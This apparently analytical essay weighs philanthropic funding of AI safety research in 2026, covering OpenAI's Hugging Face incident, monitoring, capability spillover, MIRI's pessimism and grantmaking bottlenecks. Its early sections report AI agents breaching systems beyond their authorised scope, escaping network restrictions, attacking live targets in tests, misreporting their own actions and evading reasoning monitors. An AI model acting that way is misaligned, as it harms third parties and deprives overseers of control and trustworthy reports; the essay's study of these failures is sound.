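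According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This comparison slightly favors the monitor, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve it. The tests also ran without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI later found that adding them could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

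The research existed, but the company hadn't applied it where it turned out to matter. A grant to build a better monitor would not have fixed that.

OpenAI responded quickly to the attack. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) and all evaluations where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and began training its agents to stop when a task is impossible.

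A later incident allows a rough before-and-after comparison. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July, eleven days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led to their discovery. The two events differ in scale and in much else, but going from eleven days to 15 minutes is a large improvement. Staff appear to have responded more slowly than the monitoring software. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, though it isn't clear whether this alert was in that class.

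Monitoring of this kind works only while a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called readable reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee models, according to a Gizmodo article published a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

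OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and says that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

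Part of the worry is about Astra's "looped" architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that it passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before any of it appears as text. The safety experts who objected mostly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

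For a donor, this means that safety findings can lose value. A design change made for efficiency can wipe out much of the value of several years' work on monitoring, and somebody then has to pay for a replacement. OpenAI itself concludes that the field needs ways of auditing a model that don't rely on its written reasoning.

The best evidence that tests can change a company's decisions is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

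OpenAI held back a product because of alignment tests, despite strong commercial reasons to launch it. It is unclear how much credit donors deserve, since the tests were OpenAI's own. Outside groups such as Apollo had spent years showing how to test for hidden rule-breaking, and their work may have shaped what OpenAI looked for, but nobody has traced the influence. OpenAI also didn't hold back for long. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

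### Whether using it makes a catastrophe less likely

One line of research after the July attack led to a changed model. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI began training models to recognise impossible tasks and stop, and built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permitted scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

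In late September, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models, which according to Mint included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. No real systems were attacked in the tests.

Both results may well be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. But they point in opposite directions on much the same question, whether the model stays within its authority. The training seems to have fixed the failure OpenAI had in mind but left a related one unchanged, or made it worse. A donor should therefore discount any result where the same people designed both the remedy and its test.

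Testing can also do harm. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation that OpenAI was running to decide what safeguards its models needed. AISI also had an incident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Testing can still be worth funding, but a grant for testing dangerous capabilities should include money for secure facilities.

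All of this evidence concerns incidents that people survived and could study. To apply it to catastrophe, a donor has to assume that methods which catch today's agents will still work on far more capable ones. A rough calculation shows how much the value of the research depends on that assumption. Suppose a $10 million programme has a 50% chance of producing a useful finding, and leading developers would then have a 30% chance of adopting it in time. If adoption lowered the probability that everyone dies by one in 10,000, the programme would save 120,000 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. If adoption lowered it by only one in 100 million, the expected number would be 12. The same $10 million given to GiveWell's recommended charities would save about 2,000 lives.

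The evidence so far might change the first two numbers by a factor of two or three. It doesn't help a donor judge which of the two values for the last number is closer to the truth, and those values differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Would the companies pay for it anyway?

AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work, since misbehaving products bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. In a simple model, a company spends on safety until another dollar would earn it at least as much if spent on making its models more powerful. If a charity funds work that the company would have funded itself, the company no longer has to.

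Fungibility is a worse problem here than between foundations. If a donor pays for work that Coefficient would have funded, Coefficient can fund another safety project instead, but OpenAI may spend the money it saves on a more powerful model. The effect on the industry's speed is probably small, because safety budgets are such a small part of what these companies spend, but the donation still adds very little safety research.

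The objection has become stronger since July. OpenAI has put more staff and computing power into alignment, and it advertises Astra's good behaviour as a reason to delegate more work to it. Methods that keep today's agents within their instructions are now a selling point. If a charity funds a method that a company's own team would have developed six months later, the grant only makes the method available six months earlier. That may be worth something, but much less than the method itself. The same objection applies to funding defences against people who try to misuse a chatbot, or against web pages with hidden instructions for an AI agent.

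But companies also leave useful work undone. In July OpenAI had a monitor that it hadn't applied to its own tests, and applying it would probably have cost much less than the delays that followed. Customers also pay for features that conflict with caution. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. A company that sells persistence can't be relied on to be as cautious as the rest of the world would like.

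Some safety research has no commercial buyer. Testers employed by a company aren't independent of it, however good they are, and much of the value of the METR and Redwood report comes from its being written by people OpenAI didn't employ. Theory about systems that don't exist yet earns a company nothing for years, and competitors can read it for free. The objection is therefore much stronger against commercially useful training methods than against independent testing and theory.

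### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now standard in commercial chatbots, is the usual example.

The spillover can happen in two ways. Research may make a system more capable. For example, a model that has to infer what people want needs a good understanding of people, which is useful for many other purposes. Research may also make a system easier to sell without adding to its abilities. Few customers would buy an agent that sometimes deletes their files, so a method that prevents the deletions could make the agent marketable.

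Safety research could raise the total risk by making systems fit to sell. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. Its current system carries a 5% risk, so the company keeps it in the laboratory, where we assume it is harmless. Research then lowers the risk to 0.9%, the company releases the system, and the world's risk rises from zero to 0.9%. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have cut the risk from 5% to 0.9%.

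So whether the research reduces or increases risk depends on whether the company would have released the model anyway, and there are recent examples of both cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped its authority in nearly half of later tests run without the product's safeguards. But it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so research that fixed that model's faults would have brought it to customers sooner. The danger is greatest if everyday and catastrophic failures have different causes, because research on the everyday failures would then make systems look safe, and companies would release them with the more serious problem unfixed. If the two kinds of failure are related and get gradually worse as systems become more powerful, fixing the small ones also helps with the large ones.

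The usual reply is that safety research is too small to speed up AI much. Philanthropists gave it roughly $500 million in 2025. If a tenth of that, $50 million, had been as useful to the industry as the industry's own investment of about $300 billion, it would have added less than 0.02%. This suggests that a typical project does little to speed up AI. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because one idea can matter far more than its cost suggests, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

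Training methods are again the most exposed to this danger, since they change the product directly. AI control carries some of it, because a company with good monitoring may feel able to use a model it would otherwise have held back. Independent testing carries little, because a test that finds a fault usually gives the company a reason to wait.

### Do safer systems remove useful warnings?

Some people who favour policy work argue that safety effort behaves like a thermostat. An alarming incident makes companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, and they respond with more effort. Incidents then become rarer, attention fades and the effort falls. If a charity pays for work that prevents visible incidents, it also prevents the alarm that would have led others to do the same work. In the long run, safety may end up about where it would have been without the charity's money.

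In a stronger form of the argument, the charity does harm. If current methods won't be good enough for the most powerful systems, and only a severe but survivable incident would persuade governments to agree on a halt, then preventing that incident would be a mistake. People who hold this view think control measures mostly hide problems while AI systems are too weak to take over, but become essential once systems could take over if nothing restrained them. So they would like researchers to have AI control ready, but would prefer companies not to use it yet.

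The Hugging Face attack partly fits this account. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", tightened its safeguards and paused some training. Years of published research on the same dangers hadn't led it to take these steps. But warnings don't reliably prompt this kind of response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was insisting that its own safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down. Voters' response is also hard to interpret. Candidates who favoured AI regulation did well in the American midterm elections in November, but Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* finds it unclear how far AI decided the results. The clearest votes were against data centres, although local campaigns against them have mostly been about noise, electricity bills and the environment.

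Waiting for the right moment to switch on control measures also requires somebody to recognise that moment. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July didn't understand what was happening. A company that misses the significance of its own agents' actions probably can't time its safeguards to the month. The incidents that are expected to teach governments a lesson also harm people.

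The September incident is a better answer, because a safety measure produced the warning. Monitoring caught one agent within 15 minutes, before anything on the scale of the July incident could develop, so the harm was much smaller. OpenAI then told the public and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Warnings like this depend on companies disclosing what their monitors find, which they have obvious reasons not to do.

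The thermostat argument therefore applies most strongly to training that removes visible misbehaviour from current models, and to monitoring whose results stay inside the company. It doesn't apply to public testing and independent investigation, because they create warnings or make existing ones easier to understand. It also doesn't apply to theory aimed at much more powerful systems, because that work has little effect on how often today's agents misbehave.

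### MIRI's case that research will come too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, now believes that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments halt the development of more powerful AI. MIRI stated this view in its January 2024 strategy update, and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued for it in full in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

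Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers don't design a modern AI system's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and systems with many different goals could perform well. They argue that researchers can test remedies only on systems too weak to do lasting damage, but the remedies then have to work on the first system strong enough to prevent anyone from correcting it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly can't repair after launch. Spacecraft engineers at least understand the physics, they add, while alignment researchers have no comparable understanding of AI systems.

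Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. OpenAI's training produced a perfect score on one test of whether Astra stays within its authority, but the model did worse than its predecessor on another organisation's test. Astra's reasoning also became harder to monitor as the model became more capable. If remedies don't carry over reliably from one test to another in the same year, it is somewhat optimistic to expect them to carry over to a system far more capable than any that exists.

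Other researchers reply that there may be no single leap. Each generation of models is somewhat stronger than the last, companies learn from its failures, and the remedies only have to work on the next generation. Redwood's research on AI control aims to get useful work out of systems that may be misaligned, which would give researchers more time and perhaps let those systems do much of the remaining safety research. The July and September incidents partly support this reply. The agents left extensive records, people worked out what had happened, and OpenAI detected the later escape much faster. But these agents were trying to get high test scores and had little reason to hide from people, which makes them a much easier case than the one MIRI is worried about.

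Research can be a good investment even if one is pessimistic about what it can achieve. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% and thinks research could remove a hundredth of that risk is still describing a reduction of 0.9 percentage points, compared with half a point in Jones's central case. How the risk changes as spending increases matters more. If alignment needs a theory that is thirty years away, and the decisive systems arrive in five, another $100 million brings the theory slightly closer but removes none of the risk. The same amount could be enough to prevent a catastrophe if today's methods are nearly good enough.

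MIRI's argument most weakens the case for funding work on training methods, because MIRI considers success on today's models the least informative kind of evidence. It also weakens the case for theory, but only if AI development isn't halted. If a halt gave researchers twenty more years, slow theoretical work could become the most valuable research in the field. MIRI itself has kept a little technical research going while moving most of its effort to politics and public communication. Independent tests are useful even to a donor who accepts the whole argument, since a government considering a halt will want evidence that the danger is real.

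## Can the field spend much more money well?

A grant for useful research achieves little if the recipient can't find anyone to do the work. Philanthropic commitments to AI safety may more than triple between 2025 and 2026, but the number of experienced researchers certainly won't. So some of the new money has to go to newcomers, higher pay, computing power and new organisations. How much good it does depends on how quickly the field can find people to do the research, manage it, and choose which projects to fund.

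### Are there too few grantmakers?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argued that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back most of the available money. Grantmakers find, examine and recommend grants on a funder's behalf. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

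*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job, though Julian Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and has low confidence in it. Hazell had just left Coefficient's AI governance team, where he regularly saw plausibly good proposals rejected or left waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly.

Muehlhauser wanted the new staff to spend much of their time on "active" grantmaking. An active grantmaker works out which organisation is missing, looks for a founder and helps to set it up, rather than just reading the applications that arrive. Coefficient had started doing more of this because it got no good applications for many things it wanted to fund, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient had closed one of its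 calls for proposals to make room for it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied by naming five organisations that he said could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. MATS trains researchers, Palisade demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour, and Tarbell supports journalists who cover AI. He offered the list as a proof of concept and hadn't thought it through in detail.

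Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes recommended grants. It hires people for a month or two to give millions to groups like these because they seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was urgently seeking staff and these organisations still had funding gaps.

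Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes may still lack money. It may want other funders so that it depends less on Coefficient. It could perhaps do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient's funding bar requires. It may have found a use for more money only after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He added that outsiders sometimes hear of a gap that a large new grant has just filled. Another commenter noted that almost all of Alexander's five had received money from Coefficient, most within the past year.

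A donor outside Coefficient has reason to treat these cases differently. If an organisation wants independence from Coefficient, an outside gift helps in a way that Coefficient's money can't. If Coefficient has judged the extra spending to be below its bar, the problem is diminishing returns, and more staff wouldn't change that judgement. If Coefficient hasn't got round to the organisation, the shortage of grantmakers is real, and an outside gift may start the work some months earlier. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each case is, and much of the disagreement depends on that.

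Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants do some good, but less than Coefficient could do with the same money a year later. He asked only whether another $10 million would do more good than harm, which is a lower standard than Coefficient's. But his challenge exposes a weakness in Muehlhauser's case. If leaving money unspent is as bad as Muehlhauser suggests, Coefficient should lower its standard for grants until it has spent the money. Holding money back while METR is short of funds makes sense only if next year's grants will be better by enough to make up for the delay, and Muehlhauser gave no evidence that they will be.

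Alexander's five organisations would together take $50 million, which is about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 and less than Muehlhauser expected two new hires to direct to grants in a year. So the exchange is some evidence that the field could use tens of millions of dollars more immediately, with little new investigation, but it is almost no evidence about whether the field could use another billion.

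Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a small grant programme at Manifund, doubted the shortage of grantmakers for a different reason. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, he extrapolated earlier estimates of the field's size to about 1,400 full-time workers and assumed 50 grantmakers, which gave 28 workers per grantmaker. At about ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would cover fewer than three organisations, and renewing a grant to an established group shouldn't take long. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could work in the field if somebody funded them. Abramovitch answered that a surplus of money could just as well mean that some grantmakers should leave and do the work themselves.

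Coefficient Giving's later grants suggest that the staff shortage limits the number of grants more than the amount of money. In September it still named staff time as the main limit on its impact, yet it had committed $352 million in August alone, partly by making bigger grants. Its recent grants to Resolution, Redwood and a new institute for mathematicians total about $240 million, nearly a quarter of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that even a small grant requires legal and administrative work. A funder short of staff will therefore tend to neglect small and unfamiliar projects, and a donor with time to look has a fair chance of finding a good one among them.

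More grantmakers wouldn't cost much. Even if one costs $500,000 a year all told, that is less than 2% of the $30 million. Nor do they all need years of experience. Muehlhauser named four colleagues whom Coefficient had hired at or near the end of their studies and who moved a great deal of money in their first 18 months. (All four had been to Harvard or Oxford, according to a later commenter.)

Coefficient didn't lack applicants either. According to a rejection email that a commenter posted, more than 1,500 people applied in the round Muehlhauser was advertising. Muehlhauser says Coefficient often hires fewer people than planned because too few applicants meet its standard and its managers have little time. Several commenters thought the standard was too high, and his own figures partly support them. A hire whose grants were a fifth less useful than a colleague's would still do far more good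 in a year than money left unspent, unless that person funded something harmful or took up a lot of a manager's time.

Funders can also get applications read without hiring full-time staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders for its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. The fund also gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve faster grants. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Sophie Kim (2026) describes recruiting grantmakers to help her design a training course. Measures like these could probably ease the shortage of grant assessors within a year.

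It is harder to know whether more active grantmaking would help. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July, thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. If so, more grantmakers would be useful mainly if they could bring about good projects that nobody has proposed, and Scher hadn't seen enough evidence to be confident that they could. Hazell admits that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish.

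*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives one public example. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship in practical policy skills, and he arranged a grant for it. The institute had already considered the idea, so his contribution may have been to make the fellowship happen sooner.

### Researchers, mentors and managers

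Even if Abramovitch's figure of 1,400 is several hundred too low, the field is small relative to the money coming into it. At $400,000 a year per person, including overheads, 1,400 people cost $560 million, and AI companies and governments already pay many of them. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would pay for about 4,600 people at that rate. Much of that money is for later years or for things other than salaries, so the field doesn't need to grow that much. But it probably does need to grow quickly if the money is to do more than raise the pay of people already in the field.

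MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), where experienced researchers mentor newcomers, shows how fast training can expand. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that later became MATS, and the first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient's chief executive, whom Hazell quotes, MATS now runs several cohorts of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. At that rate, two or three cohorts would add about 160 to 240 people a year, or 11% to 17% of Abramovitch's total, though some of them would have entered the field anyway.

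MATS admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, so it could double in size and still turn down at least 86% of them. But it would need twice as many mentors, who could usually be doing research instead. If timelines are short, the research they give up may be worth more than the salaries.

Bringing in one more junior person is fairly cheap. By November 2026 BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field and gives small grants, had made 95 career transition grants totaling $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide. Halcyon Futures, an incubator that also makes grants, offers up to $500,000 for a career transition. The money can arrive within weeks, but most newcomers probably need at least a year before they can run their own project.

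Managers are harder to find than junior staff. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient can hire only so many early-career people before it needs people with more experience to manage them, and Hazell considers senior people much more of a bottleneck than junior ones. Experience takes years to gain, so an organisation that needs senior people quickly has to hire them from elsewhere, often from companies that pay more. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to budget for higher salaries.

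Raising pay can be an expensive way to add researchers. Suppose an organisation employs 20 researchers at $200,000 each and has to raise everyone's pay to $300,000 to attract five more. Its wage bill rises from $4 million to $7.5 million, so each extra researcher costs $700,000. This figure may overstate the cost a little, because higher pay may also keep some of the original 20 from leaving for a company. Still, a donor can't assume that an organisation does twice as much research because its budget has nearly doubled.

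### Founders

Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025) that Coefficient and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. He thought perhaps most useful activities had no significant project behind them, and listed policy advice in many important countries among the gaps. More money for existing organisations fills such gaps only if one of them wants to take on the work.

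In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* describes "top talent" as the bottleneck to progress and promises talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient wants founders who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits.

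The grants come in three sizes. A founder who is still testing an idea can get $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months. A team ready to launch can get $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months. A team with a strong record, or an exceptional new one, can get $20 million to $200 million or more. Using the smallest grant and then the middle one in full would take 27 to 54 months, a long time if transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore invites founders to apply for more as soon as an idea is going well, even after three months.

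On the same page, Coefficient advises some people not to found a new organisation, because an existing one may already have the expertise and reputation their project needs. Coefficient will consider paying for a new team there instead. This advice is sensible because the people best able to found a research organisation are often the senior researchers whom other organisations need as managers. Coefficient hopes to recruit many of its founders from the AI companies, which would avoid taking managers away from nonprofits.

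Coefficient is also funding an effort to recruit people from outside AI. Jacob Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after their first conversation. If the institute works, it will add researchers whom no other safety group would have hired. Nobody knows how long a number theorist needs to become useful in this field.

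Muehlhauser argues that grantmakers can also find founders by spending their own time searching for them, and reports strong success so far. One commenter who had incubated projects was more sceptical. He had found that starting one project himself was usually more effective than getting others to start a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and the best candidates are often busy with something just as good.

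### Computing power

Money can buy computing power within days. OpenAI gave the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack free model use worth about $22,000 per person per day, many times what any of them would have cost in salary. Small teams can now spend very large sums if they have a use for them.

A large grant is easiest to spend on computing power, and also easiest to waste there, because more chips don't improve a badly designed experiment. Unless AI systems can take over much of the design, the amount of computing power the field can use well depends on how many good researchers it has. Donors also can't buy access to companies' unreleased models.

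### Good ideas, and what applications show about them

Most funding rounds attract far more applications than they can fund, which suggests that a lack of good research ideas isn't the limit. The table covers four safety programmes, with figures from Manifund, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It also includes a general programme that Scott Alexander runs, with figures from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

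| Programme | Applications | Funded | Share funded | Size of the awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $1 million in all |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $132,000 in all |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | from a pool of £27 million that also has to pay for later rounds |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, 2025 | over 100 | 11 | under 11% | over $5 million in all |
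| ACX Grants, all subjects, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | not compared |

These percentages are poor evidence that the field needs money. ACX Grants is open to all subjects and funds about the same share of applicants as the safety programmes, so a rate of 6% or 7% may reflect how open grant rounds work more than anything about AI safety. People can apply to several programmes with much the same proposal. Applications have also become easy to write, and Coefficient automatically filters out Project Tailwind submissions that its systems identify as AI-generated.

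The rates also depend on how much money the organisers chose to give. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* set the total at $1 million and each grant at $5,000 to $50,000 before anyone had applied, so the round could fund at most 200 projects, however good the applications were.

The number of endorsed projects is more useful. Reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai and endorsed 91, but 58 of the endorsed projects got no money. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them all would have taken only $1.8 million more. Small donors could clearly do some good there. But spending a few hundred million dollars would take hundreds of such rounds, and later rounds probably wouldn't attract projects as good as those in the first.

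The UK Alignment Project is better evidence that new ideas exist outside the groups that usually work on AI safety. Applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The programme shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average award below £450,000. Recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control, and a nonprofit that wants to build an AI system designed to have little agency.

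Wider recruitment can also bring in work that is harder to classify as safety research. One of the 60 projects, at Stanford, tests a training method that should make it easier to predict what a model will learn. The researchers will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, that is capability spillover. The funding is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on the same problem, so the harm is probably small. But a funder that accepts proposals from every discipline will need people who can distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

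The field's shortage of good ideas is the limit whose cost to fix is hardest to predict. A few hundred thousand pounds pays for one attempt, but most attempts presumably fail, and nobody knows how many the field needs. There seem to be more fundable ideas than the small programmes can afford, but no open funding round has tested whether any of them deserves $50 million.

### Better applications, or more donors?

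In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants totaling more than twice the maximum it had forecast. This looks like strong evidence that the field can absorb more money. An observer might conclude that the applications were much better than the fund had expected.

But the fund made its estimate when Jaan Tallinn was its only donor. Dustin Moskovitz later joined him and paid for $29 million of the $63 million. Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, almost the same as the $34.3 million the fund recommended in all of 2025, so nearly all of the growth since then came from Moskovitz.

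The excess also came mostly from the Freedom Track, one of the separate groups in which recommenders worked. That group recommended $31.2 million against a forecast of $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track recommended $13.5 million, within the $10 million to $20 million forecast in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Recommenders can support applications from outside their own track, as they often did in 2025, so these figures don't show which kinds of project improved.

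Still, the recommenders found uses for the extra money. They made 115 grants averaging $549,000 in 2026, compared with 88 averaging $390,000 in 2025. The fund already had evidence of unmet demand in 2025, when it published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for.

The larger round also strained the process. The chief executive of the company that runs it acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some of the evaluators, and said that some applications they wanted to fund hadn't gone through. The company asked a panel of outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It uses the panel when people disagree about whether a grant would do more good than harm.

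The writer Zvi Mowshowitz recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024. In 2025 there were even more good ones, and many of the organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support.

This is better evidence than the acceptance rates, because the same person judged applications to the same fund each time. However, Mowshowitz says he did not have time to seriously investigate every promising application, and many of the ones he liked were for policy work. He was also writing before the large increase in funding in 2026. The field had good uses for more money than it got in 2025, but funders have since paid for some of them.

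Mowshowitz warns that the best well-known opportunities are probably already funded, and some of those that remain are ones other donors considered and turned down. He advises donors to use their local knowledge, for example of a researcher whose work they have followed for years. That avoids much of the problem, but the advice suits someone giving away thousands of dollars, or perhaps a few million.

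### How one organisation takes in $160 million

Resolution, the alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads, received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, almost as much as Coefficient committed to its whole technical portfolio in 2024. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

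Resolution plans to spend the money on salaries well above what universities and nonprofits usually pay, on AI systems that help with the theoretical research, and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It will also give a little to researchers elsewhere. If each employee costs $500,000 a year and uses another $500,000 of computing power, $108 million pays for 36 people for three years. An organization can therefore use a very large grant well without a very large staff, provided the computing power makes each employee more productive.

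Some of this research would have happened without the grant. In its launch announcement, Resolution lists founders from the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. More researchers from both have joined since. They were already working on alignment, and the institute's team ran the UK Alignment Project. The grant adds the extra work these people can do with more colleagues and better equipment, plus the work of new hires, minus the work their old employers can no longer do. That could still be a lot, but less than a donor would guess from the size of the grant.

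Redwood Research is an easier case because it already has managers, a research programme and a record that a funder can check. It received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient has now approved more than $70 million over two years. Expanding an organisation like this is probably the quickest way to turn large sums into research, though each new team is likely to work on something slightly less promising than the last.

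Coefficient Giving says it often encourages its grantees to think about how they could achieve more with a bigger budget, though it doesn't think every organisation should grow. This encouragement is helpful if years of scarcity have taught people to plan too modestly. But few organisations will tell their main funder that they have enough money, so the ambitious plans they submit are weak evidence that the field can spend more money well.

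### Does speed lower quality?

Funders have responded to the shortage of staff partly by investigating grants less. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, grantmakers across the field had already lowered their standards over the past year. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

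The worry is that grantmaking wasn't very rigorous to begin with. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and do fewer calculations than grantmakers in some other fields. If they also talk to colleagues less, they may not learn why earlier funders turned a project down. Another commenter argued for care by citing Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight. But a longer investigation might not have predicted how OpenAI developed.

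Coefficient replies that it has mainly removed steps that added delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar, and that the people who know most about each grant now make the decisions. A funder can also lose potential grantees by deciding slowly. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and already had other job offers. Coefficient gave them money to start an organisation, and the grantmaker involved thinks it would probably have lost them if the process had been slower.

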